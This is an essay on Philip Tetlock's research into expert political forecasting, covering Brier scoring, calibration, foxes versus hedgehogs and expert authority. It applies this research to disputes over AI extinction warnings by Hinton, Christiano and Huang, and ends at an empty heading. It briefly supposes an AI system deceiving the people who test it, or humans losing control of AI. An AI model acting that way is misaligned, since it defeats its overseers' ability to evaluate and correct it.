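# What research on expert political judgment implies for claims of authority on long-range risks

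## The dispute, and how forecasts are scored

Research on expert political judgment measures how well people who study politics for a living can predict it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the subject known by collecting probability forecasts from specialists and comparing them with what happened. Most readers of his twenty-year study remember one result, that the experts barely beat simple rules such as "nothing will change". People now cite this result outside political science, in arguments about whether anyone can speak with authority on dangers that may be decades away, such as nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

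In the claims at issue, a specialist typically says that a catastrophe is likely within some decades, or at least likely enough to worry about, and asks the public to believe it or governments to act on it. The best-known current case is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not "unreasonable", though very hard to estimate. Two months later he spoke to the European Union's heads of government in Dublin. He wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, much as drug makers must, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026).

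Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Geo News covered the interview in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He also thinks that much of the fear about AI rests on predictions with a poor record so far, according to Äripäev's *Nvidia juht AI-laboritele* (2026). Tetlock's work is relevant to this complaint about track records.

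### Two kinds of authority

Hinton wants people to believe him, and he also wants a rule about releasing models. These requests need different kinds of support. A person has epistemic authority when their saying something gives others a reason to believe it. Political authority is a right to decide, or to have one's judgment carry special weight in public decisions. Philosophers make a similar distinction between theoretical and practical authority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theoretical authority as an expert in some area of inquiry.

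Knowing about a risk is different from having the right to decide what to do about it. A hydrologist may know better than anyone when a dam will fail, but the right to order a town to leave belongs to the mayor, who may know nothing about dams. Public statements on AI tend to mix the two. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI researchers might know more than other people about whether there is such a risk. But how high it should rank among public aims depends partly on what to give up for it, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle that.

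In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby does not have to give reasons, but a government that restricts people because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to them. Who should decide is a separate question, and evidence about accuracy bears on it only to the extent that somebody claims a say in decisions because they know better.

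### How a layperson can choose between experts

Suppose, then, that the question is only whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out the difficulty in a form that later writers have kept. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The listener is a novice, with no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to judge between them, and he is not going to become an expert before he has to make up his mind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have:

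- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by third parties, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to believe, because many of the steps require specialist knowledge to check. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of superior knowledge, but warns that practised debaters look better informed than they are.

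Counting heads has a more interesting flaw, which Goldman shows with a little probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. On hearing this, the novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

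Suppose X is three times as likely to accept H if H is true as if H is false. X's acceptance then moves even odds on H to 3 to 1. If an equally good expert independently reached the same view, the odds would rise to 9 to 1. But if Y goes along with X 80 percent of the time whether or not H is true, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and they stay at 3 to 1. A hundred more people like Y would not change them. So the number of signatories on a list matters much less than how they reached their views.

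Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered what the field regards as its basic methods and facts. A Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is excellent evidence that the winner understands neural networks, but weaker evidence that the winner knows what societies will do with them. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) makes this his main charge against Hinton in *Fool's Expertise*, arguing that Hinton's claims go well beyond his field of expertise.

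A speaker's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on, and CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* put the company's market value at $5.3 trillion, which is a reason to discount Huang's reassurance. Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. AI researchers may also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people enter AI research partly because they believe AI can change the world, so the profession may lean towards expecting large effects, including bad ones, before anyone looks at the evidence.

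That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, only specialists can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get such questions right repeatedly can infer that the person has knowledge he lacks, without acquiring that knowledge himself. People with proven records can then vouch for others or train them, which gives the novice reason to trust those people too. Goldman acknowledges that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts he is judging.

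Nobody now old enough to weigh the prediction of the 2130 eclipse is likely to live to see it, but people trust the prediction because the same methods have correctly predicted a great many earlier eclipses. A short-range record can therefore support a long-range claim, provided that whatever produced the successes also applies to the distant case. The problem of transfer is whether a finding from the questions studied holds for other questions, such as those about unprecedented risks.

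Cantrill reminds his readers that Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to replace them within about five years. That forecast failed, but one example can't show how good a forecaster is. A critic chooses this one because it failed, and an admirer could as easily choose Hinton's long commitment to neural networks when they were unfashionable. A fair track record needs many forecasts, collected before anyone knows the outcomes and in a form that can be scored.

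### Scoring a forecaster

A forecast that can be scored has a defined event, a date and a probability. Many public warnings lack at least one of these. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". That judgment may be sound, but no outcome would show it to be wrong. To test whether a question is clear enough, forecasting researchers ask whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification.

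The usual measure for forecasts on a proper question is the Brier score. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the example of a 90 percent forecast, which scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

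The errors are squared so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 30 percent, 0.25 if she says 50, and 0.30 if she says zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. In an invented example, Ruth and Martin each estimate how likely the governments of five countries, A to E, are to fall within a year. The "no change" baseline puts every chance at zero. Only the government of country E falls.

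| Country | Government fell? | Ruth | Squared error | Martin | Squared error | "No change" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| B | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | | | 0.046 | | 0.214 | | 0.200 |

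Martin scores worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of politics. Yet he gave the one real collapse a higher probability than Ruth did, and on television he could truthfully say he had seen it coming. His false alarms in countries A and C worsened his score, but nobody will remember them unless someone kept a record of the forecasts.

These totals reflect two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Martin's five probabilities add up to 2.5 expected falls and Ruth's to 1.1, and only one government fell. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ruth gave 0.6 to the government that fell and an average of 0.125 to the four that survived, while Martin gave 0.7 and an average of 0.45.

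It's possible to have one skill without the other. A forecaster who said 20 percent for every country would be perfectly calibrated here, since one government in five fell, and would have told nobody which one to watch. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, calls this type a fence sitter. The Brier score separates the skills by a standard formula:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

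Uncertainty is the base rate (the past or overall frequency of the event) times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures discrimination, or how far the outcomes, grouped by the probability the forecaster gave them, depart from the base rate. The fence sitter scores 0 + 0.16 − 0 = 0.16, and Martin scores 0.114 + 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.214. The fence sitter therefore beats both Martin and "no change", but partly benefits from hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand that the frequency will be exactly one in five. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about the base-rate baseline in their own work.

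Five questions are far too few for a reliable ranking. If the government of country E had survived, Ruth would have scored 0.086 and "no change" a perfect zero. When events are rare, a rule that never predicts them is hard to beat, and a single event can reverse the ranking.

The problem is much worse for forecasts of extinction. If ten years pass safely, Hinton's 10 percent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of zero will get a perfect 0. That difference is tiny, and it would be the same if the risk had been real and the world had been lucky. Some researchers prefer a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the chance of an event at zero if it then happens. Huang told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, but if he were wrong, nobody would be alive to apply that penalty.

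### The sceptical argument

With these terms in hand, the case against claims of authority on long-range risks looks like this:

1. A person has authority about the future only if that person, or people relevantly like them, have shown that they can forecast accurately.
2. Political experts, when researchers scored them, showed little accuracy beyond simple baselines.
3. What accuracy they had fell as the horizon lengthened, the horizon being the time between a forecast and the date that settles it.
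4. Long-range risks such as extinction from AI are more distant, and less like anything in the past, than the questions on which researchers have tested experts.
5. So nobody has authority about long-range risks.

Writers have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts appeals to expert opinion in general, because expert judgments under uncertainty seem hardly more likely to be true than those of novices. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only AI, and their argument is based on novelty. They observe that a forecaster with a good record on elections would persuade nobody by announcing that aliens would land within a year. They think extinction from AI is about as different as an alien landing from the events forecasters have shown they can predict.

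The demand for demonstrated accuracy is a philosophical premise that no study of forecasters could establish. It may also be too strict. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk, although nobody has a record of forecasting civilisation-ending impacts, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using physics that works. If a well-tested method can replace a personal record, the sceptic also has to show that AI researchers have no such method, which is plausible but a separate claim.

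Distance and novelty are also separate objections to a forecast. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of people losing control of AI within three years, according to NTV. Three years is well inside the range that Tetlock tested, so if Christiano lacks authority on this, the reason has to be the strangeness of the event or the state of the evidence.

The argument does not favour the optimists either. If nobody has authority about extinction from AI, Huang has none for his estimate of zero. Geo News reported that Hinton made much the same point to CNN, saying that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before. The argument therefore gives no reason to think the risk is small. It also doesn't weaken any case for concern that listeners can follow and judge for themselves, because believing a conclusion for its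 reasons doesn't depend on the speaker's authority.

One reply is that the findings transfer poorly to long-range risks. Tetlock and colleagues themselves stress that the original study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. The other reply accepts the findings and moves authority from specialists to proven forecasters. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives this idea some support. In it, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus responds to Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities let people track who is consistently right.

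## Tetlock's twenty-year study of expert forecasts

Tetlock started collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. His first subjects were specialists in Soviet politics. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls how well people could explain afterwards what virtually nobody had predicted. That made him want to record what experts expected before events and compare it with what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, and a second edition with a new preface followed in 2017.

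### The experts and their questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people from universities, government and think tanks. Their professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", a description that Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) quote from his book in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. A typical participant had a doctorate, and participants averaged twelve years of experience in the field, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Much of the data came from forecasts made in 1988 and 1992, and most of the questions had answers by 2003.

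In the book's first chapter, available from Barnes & Noble as *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock explains why he wanted so many forecasts. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the war said the weapons would still appear. Others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make. People who score their own performance can keep defending it in these ways indefinitely. To avoid this, Tetlock asked many experts about many cases and scored every answer by the same rule, hoping that bad luck on particular questions would cancel out. He also wanted to know whether the experts held consistent beliefs and revised them when the evidence changed, but most of the later argument has been about accuracy.

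A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert rated each from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10. Collins gives two examples. After the next election, would a government keep its position, lose it or strengthen it? Would economic growth be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent? An expert who answered 2, 5 and 3 to the growth question was giving the outcomes probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields, with horizons of one, three or five years.

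This format probably explains why writers disagree about the size of the study. Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000, and Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives roughly 28,000, according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. If the 82,361 figure counts each of the three probabilities separately, dividing it by three gives about 27,450 questions answered, or 97 per expert.

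None of these numbers is a count of independent tests, because when fifty experts forecast the same election, one surprise result makes most of their forecasts wrong. But the study was far larger than any earlier one. In 1980, Armstrong reviewed about a dozen small studies and concluded that, above a low threshold, more expertise did not make forecasts more accurate. Tetlock's results were consistent with that conclusion.

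### How accurate the experts were

In 2017, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. When they were 90 percent sure that something would happen, it happened about 70 percent of the time. A review of *Superforecasting* reports that about 15 percent of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened, and that more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

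The answer scale may explain a little of this. An expert who used only the scale's whole numbers and thought an event had a 3 percent chance had to choose between 0 and 10 percent, and would sensibly choose 0. But events rated 0 happened 15 percent of the time, which is too often for rounding to explain, and rounding also can't explain why so many events rated certain didn't happen.

Tetlock compared the experts with other people and with mechanical rules to judge whether their knowledge helped them. The closest human rivals were experts working outside their own fields. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the specialists "barely if at all" outperformed these well-informed generalists. Collins reports that years of experience made no clear difference either. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong* claims that the experts predicted better outside their own field than inside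 it. The article took this claim from a blogger's account of another book and describes the questions as having two outcomes instead of three, so it is weak evidence against the scholarly review. Tetlock and colleagues say only that specialists struggled to beat "trespassers from other fields".

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had expected something similar. According to Tetlock, who recounted the remark in a master class at Edge (2015), Kahneman said in the late 1980s that the average political expert would find it hard to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

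Tetlock also gave questions to Berkeley undergraduates majoring in psychology, who did much worse than the experts. The economist Bryan Caplan points out at Econlib that this is the book's only major comparison with laypeople, and that Berkeley students are an elite by most standards. This suggests that the general public would do worse still, though Tetlock didn't test a sample of the public. The comparison does at least show that knowing something about politics helps. The gains seem to come between the level of a psychology student and that of a well-read professional, and then to flatten out.

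The mechanical rules were harder to beat. One kind uses only past frequencies, so if incumbents have won 80 percent of elections, it gives every incumbent an 80 percent chance. Another extrapolates, predicting that the recent past will continue. Tetlock and colleagues say that experts had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Collins reports that simple extrapolation beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. These generalised autoregressive distributed lag models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

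Part of the reason is that people expect too much change in the short term, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton. An expert on a country can think of several ways its government might fall, and each of them feels like evidence. A rule based only on how often governments fall is unaffected by these stories.

Forecasts also became less accurate as the time horizon lengthened, for specialists and generalists alike. Tetlock and colleagues add that the speed of the decline depended on the region, the moment in history and the kind of outcome, so the study does not give a single rate of decline to extrapolate to twenty or fifty years.

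### Fame and confidence

The experts the public hears from most may be worse guides than the average participant. Tetlock found that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight", as quoted by Isegoria. He attributes this to the media selecting for confidence. He asks listeners to imagine a producer who invites a guest who is sure that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years, rather than one who thinks the most likely outcome is no major change but sees forces pulling both ways.

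This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations, such as attention making people surer of themselves. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a listener. Prominence in a debate is no reason to trust someone's probabilities, and this applies to Huang's reassurance as much as to Hinton's warning. But Hinton became prominent through scientific work long before he gave interviews about extinction, so the finding doesn't show that his probability is too high.

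### The dart-throwing chimp

The study is best known through the joke that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* repeats a version in which people who spend their lives studying the world are poorer forecasters than "dart-throwing monkeys". Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says that many experts struggle to beat a random guess. Academics have also taken up the idea. *Putting political experts to the test*, published in *Critical Review* in 2010, used it to argue against technocracy, or government by experts.

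Tetlock's "chimp" is a rule that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, not a real animal throwing darts. This rule forecasts much better than picking one outcome at random and treating it as certain, as the scores of four invented forecasters show. For simplicity, each forecaster splits any remaining probability evenly between the other two outcomes.

| Forecaster | How often the favoured outcome happens | Probability given to it | Brier score |
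|---|---|---|---|
| Dart thrower who is certain of wherever the dart lands | 1 in 3 | 100% | 0.444 |
| Expert who is always certain | 1 in 2 | 100% | 0.333 |
| Equal odds (Tetlock's "chimp") | no favourite | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| The same expert, admitting doubt | 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.208 |

The expert in the second row picks the right outcome half the time, much better than the one in three expected from throwing darts. She still scores worse than equal odds because the Brier score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily. If she were always certain, she would have to be right two times in three just to match equal odds. In the last row she knows as much as before and beats equal odds, but only by a little. A forecaster can therefore know something about politics and still score worse than equal odds. Overconfidence is also a plausible explanation for the results of the Berkeley undergraduates,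 whose forecasts Caplan describes as far inferior even to equal odds.

The chimp baseline assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible outcomes. Exactly one of them happens each time, so outcomes given a one-third probability happen one third of the time, and the baseline is perfectly calibrated. Its discrimination is zero because it gives every outcome the same probability. To beat it, a human forecaster must gain more from discrimination than he loses through poor calibration.

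The claim in The Scholar's Stage that experts did worse than equal odds refers to calibration, the first of Tetlock's two scales. It is true but much less damning than it sounds, since equal odds are perfectly calibrated and no forecaster can beat that. Collins, referring to the overall scores, says that the experts barely outperformed the chimps. The two statements are consistent if the experts knew which outcomes were more likely but lost most of the benefit by being too sure. Tschoegl and Armstrong are less favorable to the experts, reporting that forecasters frequently did worse than equal odds when the three outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse".

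The average also hides differences among the experts. According to Life Itself's notes, Tetlock later described two groups with different thinking styles, one of which did worse than random guessing on longer-range questions while the other did slightly better.

In 2016 Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, said that the country had had enough of experts, and he cited Tetlock's findings as grounds for doubting them. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading of the book." He did not claim that the experts on Brexit were right, but he thought it dangerous to ignore them completely. His preface to the book's 2017 edition is largely about how to doubt people who claim too much without sliding into what he calls "know-nothingism".

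Tetlock and colleagues made the correction most plainly in their 2023 paper on long-range forecasts. They wrote that the original study did not show that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimps. They added that it did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it lacked data on longer horizons. People who cite *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that nobody can forecast decades ahead are relying on a study that did not test this.

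### Were the questions fair?

Caplan, who admires the book, thinks that its design made experts look worse than they are. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, he quotes the methodological appendix, which required questions to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. A question seems dumb to an expert when everyone in the field knows the answer. Caplan argues that Tetlock therefore excluded the questions on which expertise has most to offer and kept those on which experts disagree. Caplan accepts that the results show experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but if he is right about the test, they don't show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields.

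Collins also objects to the answer options. Tetlock divided the possible outcomes into reasonable ranges, which saved the chimp from mistakes that no expert would make. There was no option for growth of one million percent, for example. Suppose that the question about growth had offered "below minus 50 percent", "between minus 50 and plus 50 percent" and "above plus 50 percent". Any economist would have put all ten points on the middle option and, in almost any country and year, got a perfect score of zero. The chimp's equal odds would still have scored 0.222. The size of an expert's lead over the chimp therefore depends heavily on where the researcher draws the lines, so "barely better than chance" doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions.

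Caplan's objection answers the comparison with the chimp, but not the more serious result that experts on contested questions added little to a simple rule. A rule that predicts the continuation of the recent past would also put growth in the middle band and answer most of the dumb questions correctly, so easier questions would have raised its scores along with the experts'. Collins makes much the same reply when he says that the right baseline is simple extrapolation, against which the experts do poorly.

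It has more force in comparisons between experts and the public. Caplan studies questions on which economists agree with each other but disagree with everyone else. On those questions, the practical alternative to an economist's judgment is often a voter's hunch, and the only laypeople in Tetlock's study did very badly. Caplan thinks Tetlock should have repeated at every opportunity that "however bad experts seem, laymen are far worse." He feared that without this warning, people with eccentric theories would use the book to demand equal time.

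The political scientist Paul Quirk built on Caplan's remarks in 2010. He called Tetlock's book justly celebrated but argued that its methods severely underestimate the value of expert opinion. Experts are notorious for disagreeing, but in many areas of public policy they share fairly reliable information and advice. Quirk blamed politicians for much of the trouble, because they seize on the most extreme expert views and overlook what most experts accept. Tetlock scored individuals on the questions that divided them, so his test left out this common ground.

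Quirk's point also concerns what experts are for. A minister who asks an economist about rent control usually wants to know what the policy would do, and a forecast of next year's growth would not answer that question. Tetlock concedes much of this, telling Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at "posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options" but weak at forecasting.

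Tetlock and his colleagues respond to the objection about the difficulty of the questions in the 2023 paper. They write that a fair test of expertise has to avoid both questions that nobody could answer and questions that make skill too easy to demonstrate. It was easy to see, for example, that Pakistan was likelier than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons. If researchers filled a test with such comparisons, specialists would get excellent scores, but nobody would learn whether their training had helped. This seems right for a study of what specialists add to the judgment of other educated people. It doesn't answer Quirk, who asks how much reliable knowledge experts have in total, including knowledge so familiar that it looks obvious.

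Another complaint is that the experts weren't trying very hard. Collins suggests that many answered with little thought because they were filling in a survey with no serious stakes and no public shaming. They also worked alone, which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner conceded in a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound is hardly the ideal way to forecast. But Collins himself notes that low effort doesn't fully excuse the experts, since they should have had relevant models ready in their own fields and did no better there.

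### What follows for specialists on unprecedented risks

Hinton and Christiano are specialists in AI, and they warn about something that has never happened. The study is still relevant to how people should interpret their warnings. Its participants had doctorates, long experience and strong opinions, but none of this made them reliable judges of how confident to be. A specialist who says that catastrophe is 90 percent likely therefore needs to support the number with more than credentials. The same is true of a specialist who says that catastrophe is impossible, given how often events that the participants called impossible happened.

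The 15 percent figure is not an estimate of extinction risk, because Tetlock's questions were about much likelier events. They divided the plausible future into three options, and about a third of all the options came true. Experts' mistakes in dismissing such options tell us little about events that are rare by any account. Experts also answered in steps of ten percentage points, so the study could not distinguish a forecaster who saw a risk of one in a hundred from one who saw one in ten thousand. Much of the argument about catastrophic risk is over differences of that kind.

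Past frequencies, extrapolation and statistical models beat the specialists in Tetlock's study because they had past data to work from. No such data exist for encounters between humans and machines more capable than humans, so these methods can't be used there. A forecaster could still predict "no change", but a run of safe years would hardly test that rule. So a sceptic can use the study to lower people's trust in a specialist's probability, but not to show that a simple rule would supply a better one.

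Tetlock's study gives some reason to doubt that AI specialists would forecast better than well-informed generalists, since political specialists had almost no advantage over their colleagues from other fields. But the forecasters were judging politics and economics, where an attentive newspaper reader already has much of the relevant information. The same reader has very little information on technical questions, such as whether a particular AI system could deceive the people who test it. A forecast of extinction depends on such questions and also on what companies and governments will do, and Tetlock had no group of forecasters whose results could separate the two.

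When their scores turned out badly, Collins reports, some of Tetlock's participants said that the horizons had been too short. They argued that individual events are hard to predict but the shape of the distant future is clear. Most of them reasoned from one large theory, and their theories predicted different futures, so at most a few of them could have been right. Others said that their predictions had almost come true, but almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had failed. Many also remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had given. None of this proves that a claim about the distant future is false, but it is a good reason not to accept a forecaster's own account of how well his view of the world has held up.

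The experts' strengths and weaknesses also suggest judging the scenario in a warning separately from its estimated probability. A researcher who describes how people might lose control of an AI system is imagining a possible future, which Tetlock thinks political experts do well. If the researcher adds that there is a 10 percent chance of this happening within ten years, the researcher is also estimating a probability, which the experts in the study did badly.

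Even people who put very little trust in such forecasts still have to decide what to do. Tschoegl and Armstrong, who judge the experts as harshly as any reviewer, conclude that decision makers should "invest heavily in developing contingency plans" because the forecasts are worth so little.

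## Foxes and hedgehogs: thinking style and accuracy

Some of Tetlock's experts forecast better than others. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the better forecasters had in common how they thought, not their politics, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the two styles of thinking "fox" and "hedgehog". He took the labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from an ancient Greek poet's line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. A hedgehog explains as much as possible with a single theory, while a fox combines many partial ideas and expects each of them to fail somewhere.

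### How Tetlock measured style

Tetlock asked the experts how they thought and placed each on a scale from fox to hedgehog. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, explain that the idea draws on "need for closure", an older psychological measure of how much people want quick conclusions and dislike ambiguity. The idea also includes a preference for simple explanations of politics.

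The Good Judgment Project, a later research team that included Tetlock and Mellers, used a similar scale. Its *Survey Results*, a feedback sheet for participants, gives two of the items. Agreeing that "I often step outside my preferred framework and look at events from other perspectives" moved a participant's score towards the fox end, while agreeing that seemingly unpredictable events often become predictable consequences of deeper principles moved it towards the hedgehog end. Scores ran from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog), with an average of 3.81 and a standard deviation of 0.52. If they followed a bell curve, about two thirds of participants scored between 3.3 and 4.3. Most participants, then, were neither clear foxes nor clear hedgehogs, and Gardner and Tetlock say that the two groups in the original study overlapped too.

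### What he found

Collins reports that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. In a chapter-by-chapter review of the book for the investing site CXO Advisory, Steve LeCompte adds that this was true at short and long horizons, and for both specialists and generalists.

The foxes were better forecasters than the hedgehogs, but only modestly good ones. Gardner and Tetlock say that assigning equal odds to every outcome would have beaten the hedgehogs "rather soundly", while the foxes beat equal odds and sometimes even extrapolation, though not by much. According to LeCompte, even the most foxlike experts lost badly to formal statistical models.

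Hedgehogs did especially badly on longer-range questions in their own speciality. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising Tetlock's findings, reports that they did worse than non-specialists who just followed the news. LeCompte gives two possible reasons: a rigid view of the world may lead to larger errors the further ahead someone projects it, and hedgehogs may become less flexible as they learn more. This result is the most useful to critics of AI warnings, who can point to specialists using a theory to predict the distant future. However, the longest questions in the study looked about five years ahead.

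The hedgehogs erred in both directions. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that their average forecast differed little from the foxes' because optimists and pessimists roughly balanced out. A listener who knows that a forecaster is a hedgehog has reason to expect larger errors, but can't tell from that whether the forecast is too gloomy or too cheerful.

### Extreme probabilities and slow revision

Hedgehogs called events certain or impossible far more often than foxes did, which made their Brier scores much worse. They also predicted more change and were slow to learn from mistakes. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds after an outcome with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule behind Goldman's odds. After a surprise, foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs made 19 percent. When events went as they had predicted, LeCompte reports, foxes made 60 percent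 of it and hedgehogs made 80 percent.

Foxes underreacted about equally to good and bad news for their theories, whereas hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and little of the bad. Suppose three people each start out 80 percent sure of a theory. At each of two opportunities, an event has a 20 percent chance of happening if the theory is right and a 60 percent chance if its rival is right. The event happens the first time, which counts against the theory, but not the second, which counts in its favour.

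| | At the start | After the surprise | After the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 80% | 57% | 73% |
| Fox | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 76% | 84% |

One failure and one success should leave everybody less sure, but the hedgehog ends up more sure. Real experts varied around these averages, and some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. A long career can therefore strengthen a hedgehog's belief in a theory even when the theory has a mixed record.

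### Are bold forecasters worth their false alarms?

One defence hedgehogs offer is that they take risks that foxes avoid. On this view, when something astonishing happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it, and anyone who wants such predictions has to accept the false alarms too. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, their reply to critics on the website Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock call this one of the more plausible defences. They say that whether the hits are worth the false alarms is a value judgment.

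Tetlock tested how much changes to the scoring would narrow the gap between foxes and hedgehogs. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for correct predictions made with extreme probabilities made up for the hedgehogs' misses. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups but didn't close the gap. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, since they had more misses, but they matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

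These tests measure accuracy, but the defence can be restated in terms of cost. If one of ten possible disasters happens, a bold forecaster who gave each a 50 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a complacent one who gave each zero gets a much better 0.10. But if a precaution against each disaster costs $1 million and works, and the disaster would cost $100 million, a government that listens to the bold forecaster spends $10 million, while one that listens to the complacent forecaster loses $100 million.

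This justifies keeping some alarmists around, but it gives little reason to believe their numbers. A third forecaster who said 10 percent each time would score 0.09, the best of the three, and would warrant the same precautions. The government needs a low threshold for acting, and it can apply that threshold to honest probabilities. The bold forecaster is most useful when everyone else has dismissed the danger.

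Nassim Taleb and colleagues object to any use of tournaments to assess extreme events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) reports that they call the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and prefer extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. They are right that a good average score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare ones. But that doesn't make hedgehogs any better at forecasting rare events, and extreme value theory needs a series of past events to work from.

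Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest a more modest use for hedgehogs. Tschoegl once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, whose clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of views as well as the average. He sums up their practice as talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who moves towards the consensus doesn't help clients see that range, and people who believe an unpopular view argue it better than someone playing devil's advocate. Clients can learn from a hedgehog what might happen without accepting the hedgehog's estimate of how likely it is.

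### Theories and "if" questions

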